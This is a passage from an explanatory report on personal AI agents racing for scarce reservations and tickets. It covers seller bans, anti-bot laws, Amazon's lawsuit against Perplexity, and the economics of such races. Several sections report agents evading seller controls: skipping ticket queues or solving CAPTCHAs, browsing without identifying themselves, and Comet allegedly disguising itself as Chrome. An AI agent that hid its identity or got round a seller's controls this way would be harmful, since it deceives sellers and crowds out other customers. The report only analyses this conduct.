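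United gave two public reasons for its ban, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. An agent needs a customer's personal and payment information, which creates a security risk, and letting it act for a passenger could break federal rules, because passengers must make certain statements themselves at check-in. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, adds a commercial reason from the chief executive, Scott Kirby, who doesn't want a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. The check-in rules would justify keeping agents out of check-in, but not stopping them from buying an upgrade, so Kirby's reason fits a ban this broad better. Cross says the ban covers unauthorised agents from other companies, so United may want to choose its own agents later.

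eBay's user agreement puts more weight on permission. A version that took effect in February 2026 bars automated tools, including "buy-for-me agents", unless eBay has approved them. Among its examples is any process that tries to place an order without human review. This suggests that eBay worries most about unattended purchases, but the ban covers automated tools in general, so a buyer who checks every order may still be breaking it. Many eBay listings are for a single used item, which makes them slots in the same sense as a restaurant table. eBay has long offered automatic bidding of its own in auctions, where the highest bid wins and speed matters much less.

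Some bans have little to do with scarcity. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* reports that the kitchenware retailer Williams Sonoma has barred outside agents from its website and kept its own assistant, Olive. The retailer can usually restock its products, so it is probably not banning agents mainly to protect other customers' chances of buying. Controlling the assistant also lets a shop decide which products customers see first.

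### Sellers that let agents in

Other sellers have built a *sanctioned channel*, a connection that a seller provides or approves for AI agents. Google opened one for British restaurants on April 10, 2026, with partners including OpenTable, TheFork and SevenRooms. A user describes the dinner they want and gets a list of restaurants with current availability and a link to book, according to Service Monitor. Ticketmaster has made arrangements with Muse and with Google's assistant, Gemini.

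The best figures come from OpenTable, whose booking option in ChatGPT went live on August 10. Its parent company told investors that the option accounted for 190,000 seated covers (individual diners) in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenTable’s ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026). That is about 6,300 people a day. OpenTable seats more than a billion people a year, so ChatGPT's share was well under 1 per cent, but the company called it one of its fastest-growing channels. Because the figure includes only diners who turned up, it can't show whether Signorelli is right about cancellations, though OpenTable presumably has records that could.

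Meta has made agreements with British companies including Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and the airline easyJet that let Muse navigate their websites more easily and use their apps. If a company has no connection for Muse, the agent goes to its ordinary website, as InternetUA explains. Agents can therefore start arriving at a restaurant's website without its agreement, and the restaurant has to act if it wants to keep them out.

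Resy both bans bots and works with AI companies. Resy has announced that its American restaurants appear in Anthropic's assistant Claude. Diners can also book through ChatGPT, where they choose a time, enter their details and confirm the reservation with Resy without leaving the conversation.

These policies are consistent because Resy sets the terms of its own channel. As Resy describes it, the diner is present and chooses among tables that are already free. A platform with its own connection can also limit how often an assistant checks for available times, tie each booking to an account and cut off a partner that breaks its rules. It can do little of this with an unknown agent that loads its pages every few seconds. The ban may therefore be aimed mainly at software that Resy can't see or control, rather than at AI making bookings.

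The arrangement suits Resy's ordinary restaurants particularly well. Pablo Rivero of Resy said in FOX Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend* that scalping affected less than 2 per cent of the restaurants on its platform. If that share still holds now that Resy covers more than 25,000 venues, it comes to fewer than 500. Most of the others have tables to fill, and a booking from ChatGPT brings them another customer. At the few hundred restaurants where every table goes, an assistant that shows only free tables will usually have nothing to show. People hoping to eat there have the strongest reason to use an unapproved agent that keeps checking, and Resy has the most reason to stop such agents at these restaurants.

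### What sellers and users want

The simplest complaint about agents is heavy traffic. A website has to answer every request, including the thousands that find no table, and someone has to pay for the computers. Sellers could solve much of this without banning agents, by limiting how often each one may check or by sending alerts when a table becomes free.

No-shows cost restaurants more directly, because a small restaurant may not find another party at short notice. One New York restaurateur told FOX Business that she had hired extra people to review bookings every day and cancel any that seemed to come from bots. She was responding to resale, before New York's law against it, but restaurants could also cancel bookings that seemed to come from customers' agents. They would then cancel some bookings for diners who intended to come.

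Sellers also worry about customers who book by hand. Barmann asked whether "a regular person with human fingers" can still get a difficult reservation. Restaurants depend on people who fail to get a table today trying again next month, and those people may give up if they think software will always book the tables first.

Restaurants' interest in controlling the customer relationship is harder to separate from these concerns. Business Quarter describes personal agents as a new intermediary between restaurants and diners, one that can recommend somewhere else or eventually charge a fee. A concierge who books tables for celebrities told the *Guardian* that when a booking comes through an app, the restaurant learns nothing about the guest, who may not turn up. She has an obvious interest in saying this, because she sells her personal connections with restaurants. But Strauss, who has no such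 interest, said he would give up online booking altogether if he could. Jeremy King, who owns several London restaurants, said he was open to new technology but would stop using it if it began to work against them.

How a seller treats a well-behaved outside agent could help distinguish these motives. A seller worried about traffic or no-shows would have little reason to refuse an agent that identifies itself, checks once an hour and books one table with a deposit. United's rule would forbid a similarly restrained agent from buying a plane ticket, which suggests that control of the customer matters a good deal to United.

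The main attraction for users is that an agent can try for a booking when they can't. Someone who is at work when restaurants release tables at noon, or asleep when they release them at 4 a.m., can't compete for one without help. Before agents, that meant a friend, an assistant or a paid concierge. Agents offer much the same help to people who can't afford a concierge.

People with disabilities may have a stronger claim. Filling in a form within a few seconds is difficult for someone who has a tremor or uses a screen reader, and a phone line can exclude people who are deaf or have trouble speaking. Loosemore, who helped set up the British government's digital service, asked whether letting Muse call on a customer's behalf might be a "reasonable adjustment", the term in British equality law for a change that removes a disadvantage. He also worried that other people would misuse the argument.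 The argument is stronger for letting an agent complete a booking than for letting it check a page 300 times an hour, which does much more than make up for slow typing.

Some users want an agent because scalpers already have bots, and a fan who loses to a reseller every time may see no other way to compete. This argument is somewhat convincing where resellers take most of the slots, but the agent can't choose whether it beats a reseller or another fan.

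A ban may not stop people with reasons like these. Some users were still finding ways around the new policies in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026). Doing so may be unlawful, or wrong for the agent, even if the seller can't detect it. An agent that runs in the user's own browser, with the user's login and internet address, can look very much like the user. An agent that identifies itself is the easiest to block, so banning every agent gives developers a reason to hide theirs.

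## What do anti-bot laws forbid, and do they reach a personal agent?

A seller that bans agents in its terms can cancel their bookings or close their users' accounts. Anti-bot laws add government penalties, including a criminal conviction in Britain. Legislators passed these laws to stop scalpers, but some of the wording also covers a customer who uses an agent to buy a single ticket.

Suppose a fan asks her agent for one ticket to a concert in a hall with 5,000 seats. The ticket site has an online queue and a posted limit of four tickets per customer. The agent gets to the checkout page without queuing and buys the ticket. The fan has kept within the limit and resold nothing, but someone who waited in the queue may have missed out because of her.

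Legislators have treated such a purchase differently in four laws. The United States has the *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act. Britain has the *Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations 2018*, which ministers made under the Digital Economy Act 2017. The European Union added a rule on ticket resale to its consumer law in Directive 2019/2161. New York State passed the *Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act* in 2024.

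| Law | What it covers | What it forbids | Is resale or profit necessary? | Who can break it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOTS Act (US) | Tickets to public events in venues for more than 200 people | Getting past a technical control that enforces a posted ticket limit or buying order; selling the resulting tickets | No | Anyone | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| 2018 regulations (Britain) | Tickets to recreational, sporting and cultural events | Using purchasing software with intent to exceed the ticket limit | Yes, an aim of financial gain | Anyone | Unlimited fine, or £50,000 in Scotland |
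| Directive 2019/2161 (EU) | Event tickets | Reselling tickets to consumers after using automation to get round the purchase rules | Yes, resale | Traders | Varies by country |
| Anti-Piracy Act (New York) | Restaurant reservations | Listing, advertising, promoting or selling reservations without the restaurant's agreement | No, a listing is enough | Online reservation services | Up to $1,000 per violation |

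Only the American ticket law seems to reach the fan's purchase.

### Skipping the queue under the BOTS Act

The BOTS Act makes it unlawful to "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control" on a ticket site. The control must either enforce a posted limit on the number of tickets or protect the posted rules on the order in which people buy. An online queue protects the buying order, so an agent that skips it has probably done what the Act forbids.

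The clause banning circumvention doesn't mention resale. A separate clause covers selling tickets obtained by circumvention, and it applies to sellers who took part in the circumvention, could control it, or knew or should have known about it. Since Congress dealt with resale separately, a court would have little reason to read a resale requirement into the first clause.

The ban doesn't mention bots either, although they appear in the Act's name. Lawyers at Kelley Drye point out in *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* that it applies to any "person" and that even a weak security measure counts. The broker Key Investment Group sued the FTC in July 2025, arguing that Congress had meant to ban only automated buying, which the company denies doing. The Act's name gives this argument some support, but the ban's wording favours the FTC.

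The FTC reads the Act as forbidding buyers to bypass the seller's controls, with or without automation. Automation alone isn't an offence, so an agent that waits in the queue, buys one ticket and pays for it doesn't break the Act, even if it acts without human input. The seller's terms may still forbid the purchase.

A CAPTCHA is a harder case, because the Act doesn't define "circumvent". An agent that reads the distorted letters and types them in passes the test the same way a person does, so its user could argue that it didn't circumvent anything. But the test is there to keep software out. According to the *National Law Review*'s *The FTC BOTS Act*, the FTC's 2021 complaints listed using bots to bypass CAPTCHAs among the violations.

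Whether the Act protects a block on AI agents also depends on the seller's purpose. The Act would protect a ticket seller's block if it were meant to stop agents from overtaking people in the queue. But if the seller blocks agents only so that customers see its own recommendations, the block doesn't enforce a ticket limit or a buying order, and an agent that got past it might violate the site's terms but not the Act.

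Suppose the fan wants six tickets for her family, and the agent opens a second account in her sister's name. The FTC's guidance for businesses lists buying under fake identities as an example of illegal circumvention. A real sister's name, used with her consent, isn't a fake identity, but the agency's 2021 complaints included accounts in the names of friends and relatives. The family's plan to attend the concert together would not be a defence under the Act's wording.

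### Who would be liable?

Software can't pay a fine, so responsibility would have to fall on the fan, the agent's developer or both. The fan may have typed only "get me a ticket" and never learned how the agent did it. The FTC enforces the Act like one of its own consumer protection rules, so to win a civil penalty it must show that defendants knew their conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances made this clear. That would be difficult against this fan, but much easier against a user who told the agent to skip the queue.

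The Act may also be hard to apply to the developer. The House version of the bill would have banned selling software designed mainly to circumvent ticket controls, but the final Act has no such clause. A general assistant would probably have escaped that ban anyway, because most people use it for other things. A developer that deliberately taught its agent to skip ticket queues would be in a weaker legal position, especially if the agent ran on the developer's own computers.

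A purchase could therefore break the law without either the user or the developer being easy to hold responsible. No court has yet had to decide how to divide responsibility in such a case.

The people the agent overtook can't sue under the Act. Only the FTC and state officials can enforce it, and the state officials may seek compensation for their residents. An official is unlikely to spend months investigating the purchase of one ticket.

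### How the United States has enforced it

The FTC brought no cases under the Act in the law's first four years. In January 2021 it sued three New York brokers, accusing them of using software to search for and reserve tickets, hiding their internet addresses, and running hundreds of accounts under false names. The judgments came to more than $31 million, including $11.2 million against Just In Time Tickets. The *National Law Review* notes that the brokers couldn't afford this and had to pay only $3.7 million, about 12 per cent of the total.

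The FTC's next case came more than four years later. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the agency to enforce the Act "rigorously" and to share evidence with the states. That August the FTC sued Key Investment Group, alleging that the company and its affiliates had used thousands of accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets for about $57 million in a little over a year.

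The maximum penalty under the Act in 2025 is $53,088 per violation, according to the *National Law Review*. If a court counted each of the 273 Taylor Swift tickets in the Key Investment Group case as a violation, the maximum for that concert alone would be about $14.5 million. But the Act doesn't specify whether violations are counted by ticket, order or account, and defendants can end up paying far less than the headline figure, as they did in the 2021 settlements.

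In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation. The complaint alleges that Ticketmaster tolerated brokers who exceeded its ticket limits, supplied software that helped them manage their tickets for resale, and could collect fees twice on the same ticket.

Ticketmaster argued that it enforces its limits and can't be liable for what brokers do. In September 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, so the company must now hand over internal documents and data, Houghton reports. The judge decided only that the alleged conduct would break the law if proved, and has not ruled on whether the allegations are true.

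Ticketmaster is an unusual defendant because it set the limits that brokers allegedly got round. The case could help settle whether a buyer has circumvented a control if the company operating it knew and chose not to object. A similar question could arise with personal agents, because a user can reasonably say that an agent didn't circumvent anything if the ticket site recognised it and let it through.

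All these defendants are brokers or resale platforms. The FTC has shown no sign of pursuing fans who buy for themselves, and its guidance tells ticket sellers and resellers to get their "house in order". A fan's legal risk from one purchase is therefore small. Developers can't rely on this as much, because the FTC might well take an interest in an agent that skips queues for a million users.

### Britain requires an aim of profit

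To commit the British offence, a person must use software designed to help complete an online ticket purchase, intend to get more tickets than the seller allows, and act "with a view to any person obtaining financial gain."

Almost any personal agent would meet the software requirement, which is broad enough to include a browser that fills in an address. The fan in the example doesn't meet the other two requirements, because she wanted one ticket when the limit was four and didn't expect anyone to make money from it. If her agent bought six tickets for her family, she would exceed the limit, but still not for anyone's financial gain.

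However, the gain can be anyone's, and the regulations don't require resale. A paid service that used an agent to buy customers more tickets than the limit might commit the offence even if every ticket went to a real fan. It is less clear whether an ordinary subscription fee would count as the gain.

The regulations cover only the number of tickets bought, so an agent that bypasses a queue or CAPTCHA to buy one ticket does not commit this offence. It might still break Britain's Computer Misuse Act, an older law against unauthorised access to computers.

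Ministers chose this narrow offence after a review by the economist Michael Waterson. He noted some uncertainty about whether the law already prohibited ticket bots, and thought ticket sellers should take their own measures to stop them. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2018), the regulations were meant to clarify the law. They apply to events in England, Wales and Scotland, even if the buyer is abroad, but the government left out Northern Ireland because it needed consent there first.

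Large resellers in Britain can face heavier penalties under fraud law than under the 2018 regulations. In 2020 a court sentenced Peter Hunter, who had used bots and false names to buy and resell tickets, to four years in prison for fraudulent trading. His business partner, David Smith, received two and a half years. Their conduct came before the regulations, but prosecutors would still have good reason to use fraud law in a similar case, because breaching the regulations carries only a fine.

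### The EU regulates the resale

The EU rule applies later, when a trader resells the ticket. It prohibits "reselling events tickets to consumers" if the trader used automated means to get round a limit on the number of tickets, or "any other rules applicable to the purchase". The fan isn't a trader and hasn't resold anything, so this rule doesn't apply to her.

The phrase "any other rules" could matter to small resellers with AI agents. If a ticket site forbids agents and a trader uses one anyway to buy a single ticket for resale, the trader hasn't exceeded the limit on the number of tickets but may have used automation to get round another purchase rule. An introductory passage in the directive refers more narrowly to technical limits and other technical means, so the trader could argue that a ban written in the site's terms doesn't count as such a rule.

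If the fan falls ill and sells her ticket to a friend at the original price, she is still not a trader under EU law. In the United States, she may have broken the clause on selling tickets if she knew that her agent had skipped the queue, even though she made no profit.

Each EU country sets its own penalties. In coordinated cross-border actions, the maximum fine must be at least 4 per cent of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned. If turnover information isn't available, the maximum must be at least €2 million.

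### New York's restaurant law

New York's restaurant reservation law took effect on February 17, 2025. It forbids websites and apps to list or sell reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant, but it doesn't ban resale in general, according to Mondaq's *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations*. Florida and Illinois passed similar laws in 2025.

This law applies only to a "third-party restaurant reservation service", so a diner who uses an agent doesn't break it, but the company providing the agent might. The definition, in the text published by FindLaw, includes any website, app or other internet service that "offers or arranges for reserving" a meal at a restaurant it doesn't own. A personal agent that books tables could fit that description unless the restaurant, or a platform acting for it, has authorised the service by contract.

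A service that fits the description breaks the law only if it also lists, advertises, promotes or sells reservations without permission. An agent that goes to a named restaurant's own page and books a table at a user's request does none of these in the usual sense. If its developer advertised hard-to-get tables at that restaurant or charged extra for each one, the service would be much closer to the conduct the legislature had in mind.

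Appointment Trader's planned "AI-concierge" would be harder to defend than an ordinary personal agent, because the site would still be arranging the sale of somebody else's booking, probably without the restaurant's agreement.

The New York law also doesn't limit how often an agent may check for tables. Resy therefore couldn't use it against the entrepreneur whose agent kept searching for a table for his own dinner, and had to rely on its terms and its control over accounts.

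### Sneakers and other gaps

The BOTS Act covers only tickets to events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It doesn't cover sneakers, game consoles, trading cards, restaurant tables, medical appointments or concerts in smaller clubs. An agent that bypassed a queue for limited-edition sneakers might face a claim under contract or hacking law, but not under this Act.

Members of Congress have tried to close part of this gap with the Stopping Grinch Bots Act. They introduced it in 2018, 2019 and 2021, as parents struggled to find popular toys at normal prices, but Congress did not pass it. The 2021 version would have extended the ban on circumvention to products and services sold online.

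That bill copied much of the BOTS Act's structure, including a ban on circumvention that applied even to buyers who didn't plan to resell. If Congress had passed it, a parent whose agent skipped an online queue to buy one doll could have been in the same position as the fan with one ticket. A future bill could avoid this by requiring intent to resell, much as Britain requires intent to make a financial gain. But officials would then have to prove what buyers intended, and resellers could claim to be collectors.

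### Amazon v. Perplexity

Sellers of any product can also use contract law and laws against hacking. The most important test for AI agents so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. A ticket site could make many of the same arguments, although the case isn't about scarce slots, since Amazon can restock most of what it sells.

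In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon told Perplexity to take its agent out of the Amazon store and to "stop disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a trial judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the agent off Amazon while the case continued.

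Amazon had a helpful precedent in a 2016 case, described in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Facebook users had given their login details to a company called Power Ventures, but Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop entering Facebook's site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could withdraw the company's permission despite the users' consent, and that Power Ventures had gained unauthorised access under the CFAA by continuing after the letter. On this reasoning, a customer's consent would not have protected Perplexity.

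The Ninth Circuit nevertheless threw out the injunction on August 4, 2026. McCarthy (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The CFAA applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and the judges described Comet's assistant as "a tool, not a person". They reasoned that the customers using this tool through their own computers had accessed Amazon's computers, and Perplexity had not. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim.

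The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, and they relied on the principle that courts generally read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 10 the court denied Amazon's request to reconsider.

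The ruling is a narrow victory for AI agents because the court limited it to the meaning of "access" and the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. An agent that runs on its developer's servers could be a harder case, because the developer's computers would contact the seller's site.

The court's reasoning may also shift responsibility towards users, because if the customer is the one accessing the site, the customer is also the one who has agreed to its terms. In a footnote, the court confirms that Amazon can still regulate users' access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asked whether Amazon might now bring claims against Perplexity's users instead.

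A breach-of-contract claim against someone who buys one ticket would usually be worth very little, because the seller would have sold the ticket to somebody else at the same price. Cancelling the order or closing the account is a stronger remedy, as United's and eBay's rules illustrate. A criminal case based only on broken terms would also be difficult, because the Supreme Court warned in 2021 against reading the CFAA to make criminals of people who break everyday computer-use rules.

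Developers may still be liable for helping the people who operate their software. Goldman recalled a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, which supplied software to ticket brokers during a rush for Hannah Montana tickets. As he understood the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG passed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster wouldn't block them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. An AI company that rotated addresses to hide its agents might look more like RMG than like Perplexity.

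Amazon has since relied more on its terms. On September 20, 2026, it began blocking Meta's agent Muse, saying that the agent's access broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint the next day, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the judges. If Amazon can prove this and the point was important to the ruling, a court could reach a different conclusion about who accessed Amazon's store.

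Amazon also complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. A court could investigate these factual questions, but Amazon's general position doesn't depend on the answers. Amazon argues that outside agents should act openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part. Under that rule, sellers of scarce slots would decide whether any customer may use an agent to compete for them.

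### Should governments cap resale prices?

Anti-bot laws are meant to stop resellers from buying tickets, while a cap on resale prices is meant to remove their reason for buying them. If nobody could have resold a Beyoncé ticket for more than it cost, REPS could not have made the $109 per ticket it allegedly did, and it would have had no reason to run 1,300 accounts.

The British government announced in November 2025 that it would ban the resale of tickets for more than their original cost, including unavoidable fees. It had earlier consulted on allowing mark-ups of up to 30 per cent. It also planned to limit the fees that resale sites charge, and to stop people from reselling more tickets than they could have bought in the original sale. Sites that broke the rules could be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The government said it would legislate when parliamentary time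 allowed.

The government estimated that the cap would save fans about £112 million a year and let them buy 900,000 more tickets directly from the original sellers. Both forecasts depend on resellers obeying the cap or leaving the market.

A resale price cap would probably be easier to enforce than a ban on bots. Investigators need purchase records, account details and often evidence from inside a broker's business to prove circumvention. They can find a ticket listed above the legal price on a public resale site just by comparing the listing with the original price, and the site can make the same comparison before it publishes the listing.

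Consumer groups want the EU to go further than its present rule on bots. Euroconsumers' *Can the Digital Fairness Act finally end ticket resale turmoil?* (2026) calls for an EU-wide ban on resale above face value. The existing directive lets each country decide whether to regulate resale prices. A resale cap would not lower the original price of a ticket, and the group's *Resale Position Paper* (2026) argues that governments also need to address weak competition and opaque pricing in the original sale.

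Some economists defend resale because it moves tickets to the people who value them most, and they object that a price cap prevents this. If resale is capped at £50, someone who paid £50 for a ticket and values the evening at £60 is better off keeping it than selling it to a fan who would pay £200. If the first buyer falls ill and sells, the capped price also doesn't show which fan wants the ticket most. But as with restaurant tables, the higher bidder may just be richer.

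Opponents also argue that a cap sends buyers to social media and other places where they have less protection. When Britain announced its plan, the resale site Viagogo said that fraud rates were nearly four times as high in countries with caps, such as Ireland and Australia. The risk is plausible, because a seller who wants £200 for a £50 ticket can't advertise it on a law-abiding site. But Viagogo earns money from resale, and differences between countries can have many causes. Fraud rates in the same country before and after a cap would be better evidence.

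A cap would restrain personal agents less, because their users want to attend the concert rather than make a profit. With fewer resellers in the original sale, each fan should have a better chance of a ticket at the normal price. But people who now wait and pay £200 on a resale site would have to compete in that sale too, and some of them would send agents.

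## What does a race between agents cost, and who loses it?

Even if every reseller disappeared, a thousand fans might still want 100 tickets, and each would have a reason to try a little harder than the others. Economists were studying races like this long before AI agents existed, and they often find that contestants use up much of a prize's value trying to win it, which they call *rent dissipation*.

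### Paying with time

*A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel, 1974) analyses goods that go to whoever arrives first. Suppose a restaurant gives tables to the first 100 people in line at noon. Each table is worth $60 to a diner beyond the cost of the meal, and everyone's time is worth $20 an hour. If the line usually forms at 11, anyone who comes at 10:55 is sure of a table, so other people start coming earlier still. This stops at 9, when the three-hour wait takes $60 worth of time, as much as the table is worth. Together, the diners give up $6,000 worth of time for tables worth $6,000, and the restaurant gains nothing from their waiting.

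The loss is smaller when people value their time differently. If the line still forms at 9, someone whose time is worth $10 an hour gives up only $30 worth of time by waiting and keeps the other $30, while someone whose time is worth $40 an hour stays at home. So waiting in line favours people with time to spare.

Waiting takes an agent's user almost no effort, so a long wait no longer discourages people who have agents. Something else then decides who wins, such as speed or how often each agent checks the page. Making racing easier may lead to more of it, as it did when the US government opened land in Oklahoma to settlers who raced to claim it. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, studied more than 73,000 claims from five land rushes and a lottery. Settlers travelled faster when the land was better and when racing was easier, which suggests that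 racing used up much of what they might have gained.

### The Tullock contest

A simple model named after the economist Gordon Tullock shows how much a race can cost. In a Tullock contest, each person's chance of winning is their share of everyone's spending. Someone who spends x on winning a slot worth V, while all the others together spend y, expects to gain

Vx/(x + y) − x.

An extra dollar of spending raises the first part by Vy/(x + y)², so it is worth spending until that amount falls to one dollar. With n equal contestants, y is (n − 1)x, and each of them stops at

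x = V(n − 1)/n².

If ten people send agents after a slot worth $100, each spends $9 and together they spend $90. Each has a 10 per cent chance of winning, worth $10, so each expects to gain only $1. In a free lottery, each would expect to gain $10.

Spending more wouldn't help any of them. A person who spent an extra dollar, raising their spending to $10, would have a 10 in 91 chance of winning, worth about 99 cents more than their chance before. They would all do better if they agreed to spend $1 each, since each could then expect to gain $9. But the agreement would be hard to keep, because someone who secretly spent $21 would win 70 per cent of the time and could expect to gain $49.

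The waste grows with the number of contestants. Two people together spend an amount equal to half the prize's value, and a hundred spend 99 per cent of it.

The formula assumes that everyone values the slot equally, knows how many rivals there are and cares only about average gains. It also assumes that a little more effort brings a slightly better chance of winning. But in many drops the fastest request wins outright, and an agent a tenth of a second slower gets nothing. In theory, equal contestants in a race like that will together spend the whole value of the prize on average, even if there are only two. People in laboratory contests often spend more than the theory predicts.

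Some of this spending goes to AI companies as profit and is not a loss to society as a whole. If a user pays $9 for an agent that costs $1 to run, the user loses $9, but society loses only the $1 of computing, because the other $8 goes to the AI company.

### When the seller pays for the race

Contestants in Tullock's model stop spending when another dollar of effort would return less than a dollar. Polling costs an agent's user almost nothing, so the user has no such reason to stop, and the seller pays for the extra traffic.

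Suppose a thousand agents are watching for a cancelled table, and a thousand requests cost the booking platform one cent. If every agent checks once every ten minutes, the platform pays $1.44 a day. If every agent checks once a second, it pays $864. Each agent has the same chance of getting the table in both cases.

The site may also slow down or fail for other customers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of whether agents searching on people's behalf could cause enough congestion to cancel out the benefits of easier searching. That seems most likely where the people who send agents pay nothing for the traffic.

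Agents could also waste slots by all trying for the same ones. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents crowded onto one of two resources and left capacity at the other unused. Agents running on one model chose the same resource every time, even after learning that nine agents were active. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes agents that had to decide whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity. When the resource was scarce, using a greater variety of models and letting agents learn from experience made overload worse. These were small artificial groups, but personal agents that behaved similarly might all try to book one famous restaurant while a good one nearby had empty tables.

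### Why each user still wants an agent

Suppose 1,000 people want 100 slots and 100 of them have agents. The seller fills the slots one at a time, and each agent user still without a slot is ten times as likely to get the next one as a person without an agent. Agent users win about half of the first few slots. As fewer of them remain, other people win a larger share of the later slots. By the end, about 46 of the 100 agent users have a slot, compared with about 54 of the other 900 people.

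The same calculation for other numbers of agent users gives these chances:

| People with agents | Chance with an agent | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 65% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 46% | 6% |
| 500 | 18% | 2% |
| 900 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | – |

If a slot is worth $100 and an agent costs $5, the first person to get an agent raises the value of their chance from $10 to $65. The last person without one can raise theirs from about $1 to $10. Getting an agent is therefore worth more than $5 to each person, however many others already have one. But once everyone has one, each person's chance is back to 10 per cent and they have paid $5, so their expected gain is $5, half what it was before agents arrived.

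This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each person does better by taking a step that leaves them all worse off if everyone takes it. A user who gives up their agent on principle would cut their own chance from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent and barely help anyone else.

The factor of ten is only an illustration, because an agent's real advantage differs so much between a noon drop and a late-night cancellation.

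### How much effort does resale attract?

*Resale and Rent-Seeking* (Leslie and Sorensen, 2014) provides the best estimate of wasted effort in ticket sales. It combines Ticketmaster's records of original sales for major rock concerts with resale records from eBay and StubHub. In its model, fans and brokers first decide how hard to try for an early place in the sale, then choose whether to buy at once or wait for resale, knowing roughly what resale prices will be.

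Resale moved tickets to people who valued them more, which raised the tickets' total value to the people who used them by an average of 5 per cent. But it also gave people more reason to compete in the original sale. That extra effort and the costs of reselling cancelled out a third of the benefit, leaving a net gain of a little over 3 per cent. *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale* (2010), Leslie and Sorensen's earlier version of the study covering 56 concerts, put the offset at more than half, so the figure depends a good deal on how they built the model. They had no direct record of fans' effort, so they inferred it from how fast tickets sold and what happened to those tickets later.

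These averages may also understate the problem at the most popular concerts. In the 2010 version, buyers resold 5 per cent of tickets, but 17 per cent at the concert with the most resale. Concertgoers lost most from resale, because resellers took more value than they created.

The earlier version also found that the original sales gave out tickets much more efficiently than a random draw would have, because the people who wanted them most tried hardest. That effort was a burden on buyers, but it helped get tickets to keen fans. Agents could weaken this effect because asking one to try for a ticket takes so little effort. The race might then give out tickets almost at random and still be more wasteful than a lottery.

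### Races in financial markets

Stock exchanges keep much better records of races between machines. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When news changes what a share is worth, firms race to accept offers still standing at the old price before the traders who made them can cancel.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed speed races between trading firms on the exchanges' rules and proposed handling orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second. They studied price gaps between two investments that follow the same index of large American companies, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Firms spent heavily on faster connections, and the typical gap shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

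Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured races across a whole stock market. They obtained about 2.2 billion messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. These records include failed orders, which ordinary market data leave out, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

Aquilina and colleagues found that firms raced to trade the shares of a typical large British company 537 times a day, or about once a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and an average race was worth only about £2. But races made up 22 per cent of trading in these shares. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, and most of the outdated offers that winners accepted came from traders outside this group. Investors pay for this when they trade, because people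 who offer to buy and sell shares set worse prices to cover what they lose in races. Without the races, the part of the cost of trading that comes from these prices would be about 17 per cent lower.

The researchers extended the British results to other countries and estimated that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion under other assumptions. The estimate measures the prizes, so it doesn't show how much firms spend trying to win them.

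A race for restaurant tables has the same basic cause, because the seller also handles requests in the order they arrive. If one company's agents can book in half a second, another company has a reason to build agents that can book in a quarter of a second.

A trading firm can enter thousands of races a day, so a small improvement in speed may be worth millions. A diner who wants one table on Saturday wouldn't pay for a private microwave link, but an AI company might pay for faster agents because it can spread the cost over millions of users. Many cancelled tables also stay available for seconds or minutes, so agents have much less reason to compete over millionths of a second. The trading studies show that machines can keep racing long after extra speed has stopped being useful, but their dollar figures are a poor guide to what restaurant agents will cost.

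### What agents could save

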